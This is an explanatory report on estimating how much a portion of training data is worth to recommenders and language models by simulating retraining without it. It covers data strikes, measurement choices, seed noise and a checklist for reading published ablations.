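# Measuring the value of user data to AI systems by simulating models trained without a portion of the data

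## What it means to ask how a model would do without some of its data

Recommender systems, search engines, language models and chat assistants all learn from data, much of it from the public, such as ratings, clicks, posts, books and conversations. A developer can measure what part of that data is worth to a system by training the system again without that part and comparing the two versions. This comparison uses a data counterfactual, a scenario in which a model learns from different data than its developer actually used. An experiment that removes part of the training data and measures what changes is called an ablation.

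### Training, testing and the data people supply

For present purposes, a trained model is a very large collection of numbers that turns an input into a prediction. Training sets those numbers. In a copyright case that thirteen authors brought against Meta over its Llama models, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how this works for language models. The training program takes a piece of text, hides a word, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model according to whether the prediction was right. It does this billions or trillions of times. A recommender system learns in much the same way, by predicting how a person will rate a film and correcting itself against the person's actual rating.

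The training data therefore limits what a model can produce. The judge gave the example of an image generator whose only training picture of a bridge showed the Golden Gate. A user who asks it for a bridge will probably get an orange-red suspension bridge. A Meta witness made the same point about text, saying that a model trained only on social media posts would write poor computer code. Both remarks are informal data counterfactuals that don't quantify the difference the data makes.

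To measure how well a model does, developers test it on examples they kept out of training, called held-out test data. A model can do well on examples it has already seen simply by memorising them. A benchmark is a test with fixed questions and a fixed scoring rule that many developers share so that they can compare models. The quality score is the number used to compare two models, such as the percentage of correct answers, a prediction loss (a penalty that grows as the model's predictions get worse), or the revenue that a service earns.

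Vincent (2022), in *Data Leverage*, a doctoral thesis on what the public's data is worth to technology companies, describes the main kinds of data. Search engines depend on records of what people click and on what volunteers write, above all Wikipedia. Recommender systems use star ratings and browsing histories. Image classifiers need people to label pictures, and some people do this without knowing it, for example when they take a reCAPTCHA test on a website. In this report, "interaction data" means records of what people do with a service, as distinct from works such as books and articles that people wrote for other readers.

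Language models use both. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they learn from a broad collection of text. According to the US District Court's order, about two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and Llama 2 came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia, the code-sharing site GitHub and two collections of books. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and satisfy users. Conversations are useful at this stage, and so are votes, in which a user marks an answer as good or bad or picks the better of two. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta's AI tools as products that collect users' conversations to improve their responses.

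### Reading the value of a removal off a grid

The simplest measure of what some data contributes is its leave-one-out value:

$$V(S) = U(D) - U(D \setminus S)$$

*D* is all the training data, *S* is the removed set, and *D* ∖ *S* is the rest. *U* is the quality score of a model trained on the data in brackets. *V*(*S*) is the number of points the system loses when *S* is removed. The "one" in "leave-one-out" can be a single rating, one person's data, or the data of ten million people, as long as it is all removed together.

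The compact notation leaves out the choice of learning procedure, *A*, and test, *E*. The notes on formalism at Data Counterfactuals, a website about comparisons of this sort, include both by writing the score as *U*(*A*(*D*), *E*). Changing either *A* or *E* can change the value of *S*, even when the data stays the same. When the score is a loss, lower is better, so one reverses the subtraction so that a positive result still means the data helped.

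In his March 2026 memo introducing the site Data Counterfactuals, Nicholas Vincent proposes imagining that there are only four units of data, which could be four single examples or four enormous collections. The possibilities form a grid with a row for every possible training set and a column for every possible test set. Each cell holds the score of a model trained on that row's data and tested on that column's. A leave-one-out value is the difference between two cells in the same column.

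Suppose the four units are fiction, science articles, social media posts and computer code. Here are five of the rows, with invented scores out of 100:

| Training set | Science questions | Story writing | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Without science articles | 68 | 75 | 69 |
| Without fiction | 80 | 66 | 70 |
| Without social media posts | 79 | 73 | 71 |
| Without fiction and posts | 77 | 50 | 70 |

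Removing the science articles lowers the model's score on science questions from 80 to 68, so their leave-one-out value is 12 points on that test and zero on story writing. Their value always depends on the test and on what other data the model is trained on. Values can also be negative. In this example, the model programs slightly better without the social media posts, so their value for programming is −1.

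The last row shows why the value of a group of sources can't be found by adding up their separate values. Removing the fiction lowers the story-writing score by 9 points and removing the posts lowers it by 2, but removing both lowers it by 25, much more than the sum of 11. A model can learn ordinary narrative prose from either source, so removing one does less damage while the other remains. Adding can also overstate the joint loss. If photographs are useless without their captions and captions without their photographs, then removing either one destroys the whole benefit, and adding the two losses counts it twice. Because leave-one-out values don't generally sum to the total, people who want to divide a total among contributors usually use something like the Shapley value, which is a contributor's average addition over all the orders in which contributors could join.

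Four units give sixteen possible training sets, counting the empty one, and twenty units give more than a million. Vincent acknowledges that nobody could fill in such a grid for a real system, and presents it as a teaching device. Even the interactive version at Data Counterfactuals trains no models. Its default scores measure how much the training set and the test set overlap, and the site warns against reading them as accuracy. In practice, researchers fill in a few cells and have to draw conclusions from those.

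### Where the question came from

Two groups arrived at this comparison for different reasons. One wanted users to be paid. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked the culture of "free" online services because users neither receive anything for their data nor pay for what they get. He then developed the idea with four economists in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). They write that companies now treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that is theirs to collect. If society treated it as labour instead, they argue, the returns would go mainly to the people who produce it, which would encourage them to produce more and better data.

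The proposal depends on user data being worth a lot, which Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues knew was open to doubt. They concede that when estimating any one fixed quantity, each further piece of data soon adds very little. But they reply that machine learning keeps moving on to harder tasks, many of which can't be attempted without a lot of data, so returns might fall slowly or even rise. They find the dominance of a few large firms consistent with this. This is weak evidence, since large firms have other advantages, such as network effects and money. They also note that AI companies usually have records of how their algorithms performed on different sets of data, which makes the contribution of data easier to measure than that of most other inputs to a product.

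In their book *Radical Markets* (2018), Posner and Weyl, a law professor and an economist, extended the comparison between data and labour to strikes. A union of users might have the bargaining power that a single user lacks when threatening to withdraw data from Facebook or Google. It could call on members to stay away for a day, or route their access through its own platform and shut that off during a dispute. Posner and Weyl liked that such a strike would also be a boycott, depriving the company of advertising revenue as well as data. This complicates measurement, because a leave-one-out value covers only the damage that the missing data does to the model, and a company might give in over lost advertising long before its model got any worse.

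The other group wanted to explain what models do. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a model's prediction would change if one training example had not been there. Their removed set was a single example, and their quality score was typically the loss on a single test example. Retraining once for every example was far too slow, so they estimated the answer with influence functions, formulas that use gradients to predict the effect of a removal. Studying individual predictions is useful because leaving out one of millions or billions of examples generally does little to a model's overall behaviour but may still matter for a particular prediction, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). The economists cited Koh and Liang's work in 2018 as a promising way to value data.

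The two lines of research meet in *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021), which defines data leverage as the power that people have over a company because its technology depends on their data. The paper describes three ways to use this power. People can feed a system misleading data (data poisoning), give their data to a competitor they prefer (conscious data contribution), or withhold or delete data so that the company has less to train and run its systems on (a data strike). Under the paper's definition, one person can hold a data strike. From here on, the term means a coordinated withholding or deletion by users who want to put pressure on a company, because one person exerts almost none.

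People can join a data strike without leaving a service. Vincent and colleagues give the example of an Amazon customer who keeps buying but stops writing reviews. Deleting old data is harder to make effective, because a model keeps what it has learned until the company retrains or discards it. There is some precedent for forcing a company to discard a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photographs and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

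On this account, a strike is judged by whether the missing data makes the system noticeably worse, which is a leave-one-out value with the strikers' data as the removed set. Vincent had already simulated strikes against film recommenders in 2019 by retraining them without the strikers' ratings. The 2021 framework gives small groups less reason for hope than the economists' argument might suggest. It cites many studies in which additional data brought diminishing returns, so a small strike against a company with plenty of data may have little noticeable effect, while the same people could help a small competitor a lot.

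An ablation removes data from an existing collection, which makes it an imperfect match for a data strike. As Vincent points out in the Data Counterfactuals memo, people can also change what data a company can obtain, or what data the world produces at all, and those are separate interventions even if the same arithmetic describes them.

### Who asks it now

Users who are organising want to know how many of them would have to withhold their data to have an effect. Vincent's *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, also from March 2026, mentions QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI whose organisers claimed 1.5 million participants. In the same month a US campaign, the National Data Strike, asked every American to spend an afternoon locking down their data and to stay off social media on March 15. Users can also withhold data without a campaign by changing their settings, and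 the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) is one of several guides to doing so.

Vincent acknowledges that one person's data may add little to a model with many contributors. In an invented example in the *Short Guide*, one person among ten contributors might raise a model's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent, while one among ten million might add 0.001 points. Vincent is more hopeful about specialised fields, where the ten people who know a subject well may be the only source of good data about it.

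Rights holders have to decide whether to license their work, and at what price. The evidence in the Llama case shows that Meta, as a developer, faced the same question. Its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books. In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis, an unauthorised online library, to find out whether its contents were worth training on, and planned to seek licences if they were. Negotiations went badly, and in spring 2023 the company decided to train on the downloaded books anyway.

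The US District Court ruled for Meta on the claim over copying the books for training, but stressed that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and that training on protected works without permission will often be illegal. It also held that authors are not entitled to the market for licensing their books as training data. A large leave-one-out value would not by itself have won the case, because harm to the market for the original work matters most in US fair use law. The judge did reason that if the books are as necessary as AI companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them.

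The campaign group RadicalxChange, in recommendations on the EU's data union strategy, calls for union representatives to negotiate prices and licensing terms for whole sectors. The removed set would then be a sector's entire output, which could be worth much more than the sum of what each member's data is worth alone, as with the fiction and the posts in the grid. A competition authority worried about a dominant search engine's store of clicks needs a different pair of rows, one with the dominant firm's data and one with the data a rival can collect.

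Developers ask how a model would do without some of its data because they need to decide which data to buy, clean or throw away before an expensive training run. They can run the experiment because they have the data and the computers. Vincent's memo names Meta and the nonprofit institute AI2 among the developers that have run such experiments.

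## Setting up the comparison: what is removed, what replaces it and how quality is scored

Two teams could remove the same people's data from the same model and report quality losses of 3 percent and 30 percent without either making a mistake. One team might have replaced the removed data with other data, and the two might have divided the loss by different quantities. Whose data they remove and which test they use can change the result just as much.

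### Whose data to remove

For users, the smallest removed set of interest is everything one person has contributed. Machine learning researchers more often remove single data points, which is a different experiment because one person may have supplied hundreds of ratings and several people may have contributed to one conversation. Vincent and colleagues attribute a data point to anyone who could ask for its deletion now or could have changed it by behaving differently at the time. One person's data adds so little to a large system that removing it is mainly useful for studying privacy or a model for a very narrow field, such as one trained on a geology student's own measurements.

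Removing a random share of users suits someone who wants to know how many people a data strike needs, because the researcher can repeat the removal at 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent and draw a curve. It matters that all of each selected user's data is removed. In one dataset that Vincent and colleagues used, 72,000 people had supplied 10 million film ratings, about 140 each. Deleting a tenth of the ratings at random would leave almost everyone with most of their history, whereas deleting a tenth of the people removes 7,200 histories and leaves the others whole. For two of their four datasets (small pictures, and comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages), they had no record of who had contributed what, so they removed random data points instead. Many well-known public datasets lack such records, partly to protect privacy, and applying results from them to people leaving requires assuming that removing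 random data points has a similar effect.

Real strikers share a language, a taste or a grievance, and friends recruit friends, so they are not a random share of users. Neither are publishers that opt their websites out of AI crawling. Removing a random share of the same size will understate the damage if the group supplies something scarce, and overstate it if the group's data mostly duplicates other people's. Vincent and colleagues suggest weighting possible groups by how likely their members are to act together, but leave that to future work.

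Removing a whole source is the easiest option for a language model, because developers usually store each source separately. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 25 collections of text. One was Dolma 1.7, an open collection of 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Four others were versions of Dolma 1.7 without code, without code and mathematics, without Reddit, and without Flan, a set of worked instructions. A whole source is the natural set to remove for a licensing negotiation, but it is less suited to questions about the people who wrote the material, because passages copied from Reddit to other websites stay in the training data.

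### What kind of withdrawal the removal stands for

Because an ablation deletes data that the developer already holds, it matches a successful deletion request followed by retraining.

When a user changes a privacy setting, the company keeps the old data and loses only what it would have collected afterward. To simulate this, a researcher includes the old data in both training sets and the new data in only one. The measured drop in quality will usually be smaller than for a full deletion, except where old data goes stale quickly, as it does for news or newly released films.

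If people stop producing the data at all, nobody can collect it, including the company's competitors. Other people may then change their behavior too, as when a forum with fewer questions soon gets fewer answers. Deleting rows from an existing dataset can't reproduce those changes, so an ablation gives only the immediate effect of this kind of withdrawal.

Researchers also have to decide whether to remove the data from training or only from use at prediction time. A recommender learns general patterns from everyone's history during training, then uses each person's own history to choose what to show them. Vincent and colleagues tested a Pinterest recommender that could not make personal predictions for people it had no record of, so those people were shown the most popular items instead. Someone who hides their history from such a system immediately gets worse recommendations, while other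 users notice no change. Removing the same history only from training causes a much smaller loss, spread across all users.

For a chat assistant with web search, a training ablation can overstate the harm from removing data. A model trained without Wikipedia may know fewer facts, but if it can still fetch a Wikipedia article while answering, users will see only part of the loss.

### What to train on instead

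After removing the data, the researcher can train for less time, draw more from the remaining data, or repeat some of it.

Training on fewer tokens measures the combined effect of losing the removed data's content and its volume. This is the right comparison for a company with no other data to use. Vincent and colleagues simulated strikes this way, retraining on the data that remained.

Magnusson and colleagues instead held the amount of training fixed at 100 tokens for each parameter (a number set during training). A model with a billion parameters therefore trained on about 100 billion tokens, whichever collection they came from. That is less than 5 percent of Dolma 1.7, so when they removed Reddit, there was plenty of other text to replace it. A large developer with more text than it has the compute to train on is in a similar position. The resulting leave-one-out value measures how much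 better the removed data is than its replacement. The value can be zero even for a source from which the model learned a great deal, if the model learns the same things from the replacement.

When too little data remains to match the original amount of training text, researchers repeat it. This keeps the amount of computation equal, but a model learns less from a second pass over a text than from fresh text, and many passes encourage memorising. The result therefore depends on the number of passes, which researchers need to report. Companies could also buy or generate substitute data, but few ablations include these options.

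Keeping the training settings fixed tends to exaggerate the loss from removing data. Vincent and colleagues used the settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the full data, which made hundreds of retrainings feasible. They acknowledge that a company with a tenth of the data might have done better with different settings.

### Loss, accuracy and whose benefit

A prediction loss picks up small effects that accuracy misses, because it moves whenever the model gives the right answer a little more or less probability, while accuracy changes only when an answer goes from wrong to right or back. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this difference on 30 benchmarks. They divided the spread of scores between different models by the variation between the last few checkpoints (saved copies) of a single model. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, this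 signal-to-noise ratio was 2.0 for the usual score and 41.8 for bits per byte, a loss computed on the correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ratios were 1.2 and 7.0.

Small models also pose a problem for scoring by accuracy. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that models trained with little computation perform at chance level in mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Removing data can't lower the score of a model that is already guessing, so an ablation scored on such a test will make the data appear worthless.

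A lower loss may not mean that a model is better at anything users want. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, notes that some model designs reach a lower loss early in training by memorising quickly, yet reason poorly. Comparing models trained on different data raises the same problem. A model trained without social media posts will predict such posts badly, but that may not matter to someone who wants help with a tax form. Loss is therefore useful for checking whether removing data had an effect, and accuracy or revenue for judging whether the effect matters.

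A broad average is usually steadier than a single benchmark, but it dilutes specialised effects. If removing medical papers lowers a model's score by 10 points on one medical test and leaves its scores on nine other tests unchanged, the average falls by only one point. A narrower test can also be the steadier one. Heineman and colleagues found that a set of 16 subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, separated models more reliably than the whole exam did. A narrow test is the better choice when researchers have a reason to expect damage there before they see the results. Choosing it afterwards is risky, because one of ten noisy tests will often show a loss by chance.

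The test set also determines whose experience the score reflects. In their simulations, Vincent and colleagues scored each company on two test sets. One came from the company's own remaining users, and the other was a fixed set that no company could see, representing newcomers and people browsing privately. After a strike, the company's own test set no longer includes the strikers, so its score can hold up even if the service becomes useless to people like them. The fixed set is therefore the better measure of what the public lost, although a company deciding whether to give in will probably look at its own.

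Using a fixed test set still means choosing one, and Vincent and colleagues argue that no choice is the correct one. Sampling it by data point gives heavy users more weight than sampling it by person, which counts everyone equally. What is good for the company may be bad for the people who contribute data, or good for only some of them. For example, musicians and listeners both supply data to a music recommender but want different things from it.

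### Comparing the loss with the floor

Suppose a model trained on all the data scores 70, and a system that uses none of this kind of data scores 60, which is the floor. Researchers then remove one group's data. The model scores 68 if they replace the removed tokens with tokens from the remaining data and 67 if they don't.

| | Token count held equal | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Score after removal | 68 | 67 |
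| Points lost | 2 | 3 |
| Share of the raw score of 70 | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Share of the 10 points above the floor | 20% | 30% |

The 2.9 percent is how much worse the whole system gets when the company can replace the data. A customer choosing between products might care about that, but percentages of a raw benchmark score are hard to interpret. On a four-option multiple-choice test, for example, guessing alone earns 25 points.

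The 20 percent figure measures how much of the benefit of this kind of data depends on this group. A union negotiating over what users' data contributes would start with it. If the company has nothing to replace the data with, the union would use the 30 percent figure instead. The one-point gap between 68 and 67 is the value of the extra volume, which any similar data could have supplied.

Vincent and colleagues use the same calculation for data strikes:

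$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{U(D) - U(D \setminus S)}{U(D) - U_{\text{floor}}}$$

Measuring scores against a floor, meant to represent a model with no data, makes it possible to compare a film recommender with an image classifier, whose raw scores aren't directly comparable. The method's weak point is the choice of floor. For the films and pictures, the lowest-scoring model did no better than predicting the average rating or guessing at random, so it was a fair stand-in for having no data. For the Wikipedia comments, which a classifier had to sort into toxic and harmless, the floor was a model trained on 1 percent of the data. This was a poor stand-in, because the model already scored about 0.9 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

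The choice of floor can affect the relative loss more than the removal does. If a hypothetical classifier's score falls from 0.97 to 0.96, it loses 14 percent of its advantage over a floor of 0.9, but only 2 percent of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. Anyone who publishes a relative loss should give the scores before and after removal as well as the floor, so that readers can recalculate the loss with a different floor.

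Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. In the worked example, an error of half a point in the measured loss shifts the relative loss by 5 percentage points.

### How far apart identical runs land

Errors of that size are common. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, and the computer generates both from a number called the seed. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce models with different scores. An ablation with only one run with the data and one without it therefore measures the effect of the data plus random variation between the runs.

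In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained existing models further (fine-tuning) to reason in Greek, but accuracy wouldn't improve. For several weeks they blamed their data and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one model, changing only the random seed, and three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured, and the variation between runs was roughly twice the uncertainty from having only 1,000 test questions.

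*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) also found that scores varied widely between fine-tuning runs on some tests. Across five seeds, two tasks from a standard set of language tasks had variances of 18.2 and 12.8, or standard deviations of about 4.3 and 3.6 points.

Pretraining results seem to vary less between runs when scores are averaged over many tests. A model with 3 billion parameters in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on three seeds. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the standard deviation of a ten-test average was 0.1 points, though single tests varied by up to 0.9. That paper's figures probably understate the variation in a full ablation, because the researchers repeated only the last tenth of training, from a shared starting point.

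Scores on single benchmarks vary even more between training runs. Magnusson and colleagues, who trained their billion-parameter models three times each, report standard deviations as high as 2 points on most tasks for some collections of text. Allen-Zhu reports that accuracy varies by 2 to 4 percent for models of similar size and considers many published gains of about 2 percent to be luck.

Fixing only the starting weights or only the order of the data does little to reduce the variation in loss between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that a 300-million-parameter model's loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across five runs in which both were random. The standard deviation was still 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

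Removing data can make training less predictable. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tests a text classifier trained on growing shares of a dataset. With the full dataset, runs with four different seeds scored between 86.8 and 86.9 percent accuracy. The standard deviation was 0.73 points with half the data and 1.59 with a fifth, although each figure comes from only two seeds. Going from 20 to 35 percent of the data raised accuracy by 2.9 points, which the paper still classes as within seed noise. If a removal is large, the model trained without the data needs more runs than the model trained on all of it.

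Tests of how a model treats particular groups can be even noisier. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports how many seeds are needed to detect a difference of fixed size in speech recognition. One measure of the gap between ethnic groups needs only one seed, but a measure of the gap between accents needs 94, which the researchers describe as "more than anyone will train". An organiser who wants to show that a strike hurt speakers of one dialect faces this problem.

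Scores also vary by chance when the same model repeats a test. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so their answers to the same question vary. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on small mathematics exams and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. One of the exams has 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds more than 3 points.

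Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how far apart two models must score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the gap to be statistically significant. If each model solves about half the problems, the gap must be 11 percentage points when their scores are compared as though they came from separate exams. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeating the training run with more seeds doesn't make up for a short test, because it can't show whether the result would hold for a different set of questions.

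### How many runs are enough

If scores vary by a standard deviation *σ* from run to run, and each side of the comparison has *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a single run on each side, the standard error is 0.71 points. The 2-point loss in the worked example would be believable, but a researcher couldn't tell a loss of 2 points from a loss of 3. Reducing the standard error to 0.15 points takes 2 × (0.5/0.15)², or about 23 runs on each side.

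Even then, a true loss of 0.3 points would reach statistical significance only about half of the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a stricter formula, for a 90 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5 percent level:

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For their Greek models, the formula gives about 11 runs per side to detect the largest effect they had seen, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Both were more runs than they could do. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting a loss of 1 point takes 6 runs per side, and detecting a loss of 0.3 points takes 59. The formula is rough when there are few runs or when, as in the Greek case, one run in three collapses.

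Big differences take much less compute to establish. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two cleaned collections of web pages. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004, so the difference was about five standard errors. Every run on the better collection scored higher than every run on the other.

Using the same seeds for both models may reduce the number of runs needed. The 3-billion-parameter study compared ordinary pretraining with a version that began on artificial symbol sequences. The ordinary model's average varied by half a point between seeds, but when the researchers compared runs with matching seeds, the other model scored 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points higher. Three pairs are too few to rely on, and matching may help less when the two models train on different text. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations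 in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide, recommends a pilot of around ten seeds to measure how much the paired difference varies. The researcher then chooses the number of runs based on that variation and the smallest effect worth detecting.

For a large language model, even three runs may be too expensive, so researchers often measure seed variation only at their smallest model size, as *ReScraper* does, or run the whole ablation on a proxy model. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a public collection of pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, that anyone can use to see how much a benchmark score varies between seeds. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of one billion parameters each, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. They found that benchmarks that vary a lot between runs also vary a lot between the last checkpoints of one run,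 which makes a single run a cheaper guide to how noisy a benchmark is. Averaging those checkpoints reduces the noise, but it can't correct for a run that was unlucky from the start.

When the removed set is a random share, the result also depends on who is drawn. Vincent and colleagues repeated every removal with five different draws. By contrast, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which compares ways to select text, kept the selected subsets fixed and varied the training seed. Its error bars therefore include variation from training but not from drawing different subsets.

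### A checklist for reading a published ablation

1. Find the unit of removal. A result from dropping random data points is not the effect of that many people leaving.
2. Look for other routes by which the removed material could reach the system, such as copies in the remaining data or a web search while answering.
3. Compare the number of training tokens on the two sides, and how many times the model went over any of them. Without these figures, nobody can separate the value of the content from the value of the volume.
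4. See whether the researchers chose training settings to suit both datasets or only the full one.
5. Write down the full score, the score after removal and the floor. Distrust a percentage that comes without them.
6. Check that the full model scores well above chance on the test. If it doesn't, a finding of "no loss" is empty.
7. If the headline is about one narrow test, look for evidence that the researchers picked it before they saw the results.
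8. Find out whose questions, clicks or ratings make up the test set, and whether the people who left are still in it.
9. Count the training runs on each side and compute the standard error. For a single run with no standard deviation given, half a point is a reasonable guess for a broad average and 2 points for a single benchmark.
10. When a paper reports no significant loss, work out the smallest loss it could have detected. With three runs per side and a standard deviation of half a point, that is about 1.3 points at best.

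## Recommender systems retrained without some of their users

Recommender systems suit experiments that remove all of a person's data, because every rating or click belongs to an account and many of the models take little enough compute to retrain hundreds of times. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) used such experiments to estimate how much worse a film recommender would get if some of its users deleted their ratings, and how that compares with the same people leaving the service.

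### Strikes, boycotts and the model

In the simulation, a person who joins a data strike deletes all their ratings but keeps using the service as a guest with no history. A person who joins a boycott deletes their ratings and leaves, so every boycott includes a strike. The company then retrains on the remaining ratings, and everyone who didn't take part gets recommendations from the new model.

A strike can cost a company money if poorer recommendations lead people to buy or watch less, or to quit the service. In a boycott, the company also loses the boycotters' own business. Vincent and colleagues could simulate the immediate effects but not the later departures, so they call their results a lower bound on the damage. That description is fair for the company's total losses, but less so for the drop in quality, which the company might reduce by retuning its model or buying other data.

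The ratings came from MovieLens, a research website where people give films up to five stars. The smaller dataset has 1 million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, who also reported their gender, age and occupation. The larger one has 20 million ratings from about 138,000 people but no demographic information.

The recommender used matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and each film and predicts a rating from them:

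$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i$$

Here *μ* is the average of all ratings, *b<sub>u</sub>* adjusts for how generously user *u* rates films, and *b<sub>i</sub>* adjusts for how much people like film *i*. The last term multiplies the user's list by the film's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It is large when the film has the qualities that this user tends to like.

A film's list depends on everyone who rated it, so deleting one person's ratings makes the films' lists slightly less accurate for everyone. It also leaves the system with no list for that person, because a user's list depends mainly on their own ratings.

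Vincent and colleagues tried 16 strike sizes, from 0.01 to 99 percent of users. At each size, they picked the strikers at random and retrained the recommender without them, 250 times on the smaller dataset and 40 times on the larger one.

### Counting surfaced hits

The usual accuracy measures are averages over the people who receive recommendations, so they miss most of the damage from a boycott. If 80 percent of users left, the average error for the other 20 percent might hardly change. Vincent and colleagues therefore designed a measure called surfaced hits, where a hit is a film that the user rated at four stars or more. The calculation goes like this:

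1. Set aside a fifth of the ratings for testing and train on the rest, without the strikers' or boycotters' ratings.
2. For each user *u*, count the hits among that user's test films. Call this number *n<sub>u</sub>*.
3. Rank the user's test films by predicted rating and take the top *n<sub>u</sub>*.
4. Count how many of those really are hits. Call this *h<sub>u</sub>*.
5. Add up both counts over all users and divide:

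$$\text{surfaced hits} = \frac{\sum_u h_u}{\sum_u n_u}$$

They repeated this with five different test portions, so that every rating served as a test exactly once.

Suppose a user has ten test films and liked six. If the user liked five of the model's top six, this user adds 5 to the fraction's numerator and 6 to its denominator. If the user goes on strike, the system ranks the ten films by their average rating among the remaining users, and perhaps only four of its top six are films the user liked. If the user joins a boycott, they add nothing to the numerator but still add 6 to the denominator.

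This puts strikes and boycotts on one scale and gives more weight to people with more hits. But even a bad recommender scores well, because it only has to rank films that the person had already chosen to rate, and MovieLens users like most of what they rate. A random order surfaces roughly 62 percent of the hits, judging by the finding that a boycott by about 20 percent of users lowers the score to the random level.

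### What a 30 percent strike does

With everyone's data, the model surfaced 77.4 percent of hits on the smaller dataset. A boycott by 30 percent of users reduced this to 53.9 percent, while a strike by 30 percent reduced it only to 76.7 percent. The boycotters' departure alone, by removing 30 percent of the hits, would lower the score to 54.2 percent, so the poorer model accounts for only about 0.3 of the 23.5 points lost.

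The strike looks more powerful when measured against the floor of ranking films by their average rating for everyone. Full personalisation scored only 1.4 points above this floor on the smaller dataset and 3.3 points above it on the larger one. A 30 percent strike removed 50.2 percent of that benefit on the smaller dataset and 37.0 percent on the larger one. Small gaps like these can matter commercially. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimate that Netflix would lose 12 percent of its engagement if it recommended by popularity instead.

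These percentages combine the loss to the strikers with the loss to everyone else:

| Effect of a 30 percent strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost, users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

Strikers lose the whole benefit of personalisation because the system no longer has any ratings from which to learn their tastes. If 30 percent of users strike, the total benefit falls by about 30 percent even if everyone else's recommendations are just as good as before. The other 70 percent of users add about 18 percentage points to the loss on the smaller dataset (0.7 × 25.4) and 3 on the larger one (0.7 × 4.2). The resulting totals, 48 and 33 percent, are slightly lower than those reported, probably because this calculation assumes that all users have equally many hits and gain equally from personalisation.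 By this estimate, strikers bore around nine-tenths of the loss on the larger dataset.

Vincent and colleagues see this as a source of power that users keep even when a company has plenty of training data, because they can always withhold the data the system needs to make predictions for them. Users do have this power, but strikers who use it make their own service worse. A real company could also reduce the effect by basing recommendations on what a guest clicks during a visit, which the simulation doesn't allow.

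The effect on other users is the better measure of what the strikers' data was worth for training, and it shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. Vincent and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because among 138,000 people, many of those who stay have tastes like those of the people who left. On the larger dataset, 77 percent of users had to strike to reduce the others' benefit by the same share as a 30 percent strike did on the smaller one. That still left some 32,000 people, five times as many as in the entire smaller dataset. Their loss is large only relative to the benefit they would get from a system trained on all 20 million ratings.

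More recent work on unlearning fits this explanation. *TRU* (2026) deleted some users from a dataset of Amazon clothing purchases, fully retrained two recommenders, and counted how often items linked to the deleted users still appeared in other people's top 20 recommendations. The count fell by 12.4 percent for one recommender (from 6,604 to 5,784) and by 18.3 percent for the other (from 7,404 to 6,048). The deleted users had supplied less than a tenth of the interactions with most of these items, so the remaining users kept them popular.

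In 2021, MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* misleadingly reported that if 30 percent of users went on strike, "it could cut the system's accuracy by 50%". The score fell by 0.7 points from 77.4, or about 1 percent. The 50 percent figure is that drop as a share of the system's 1.4-point advantage over the floor. It applies only to the smaller dataset, and more than half of the drop comes from the strikers losing their own personalised lists.

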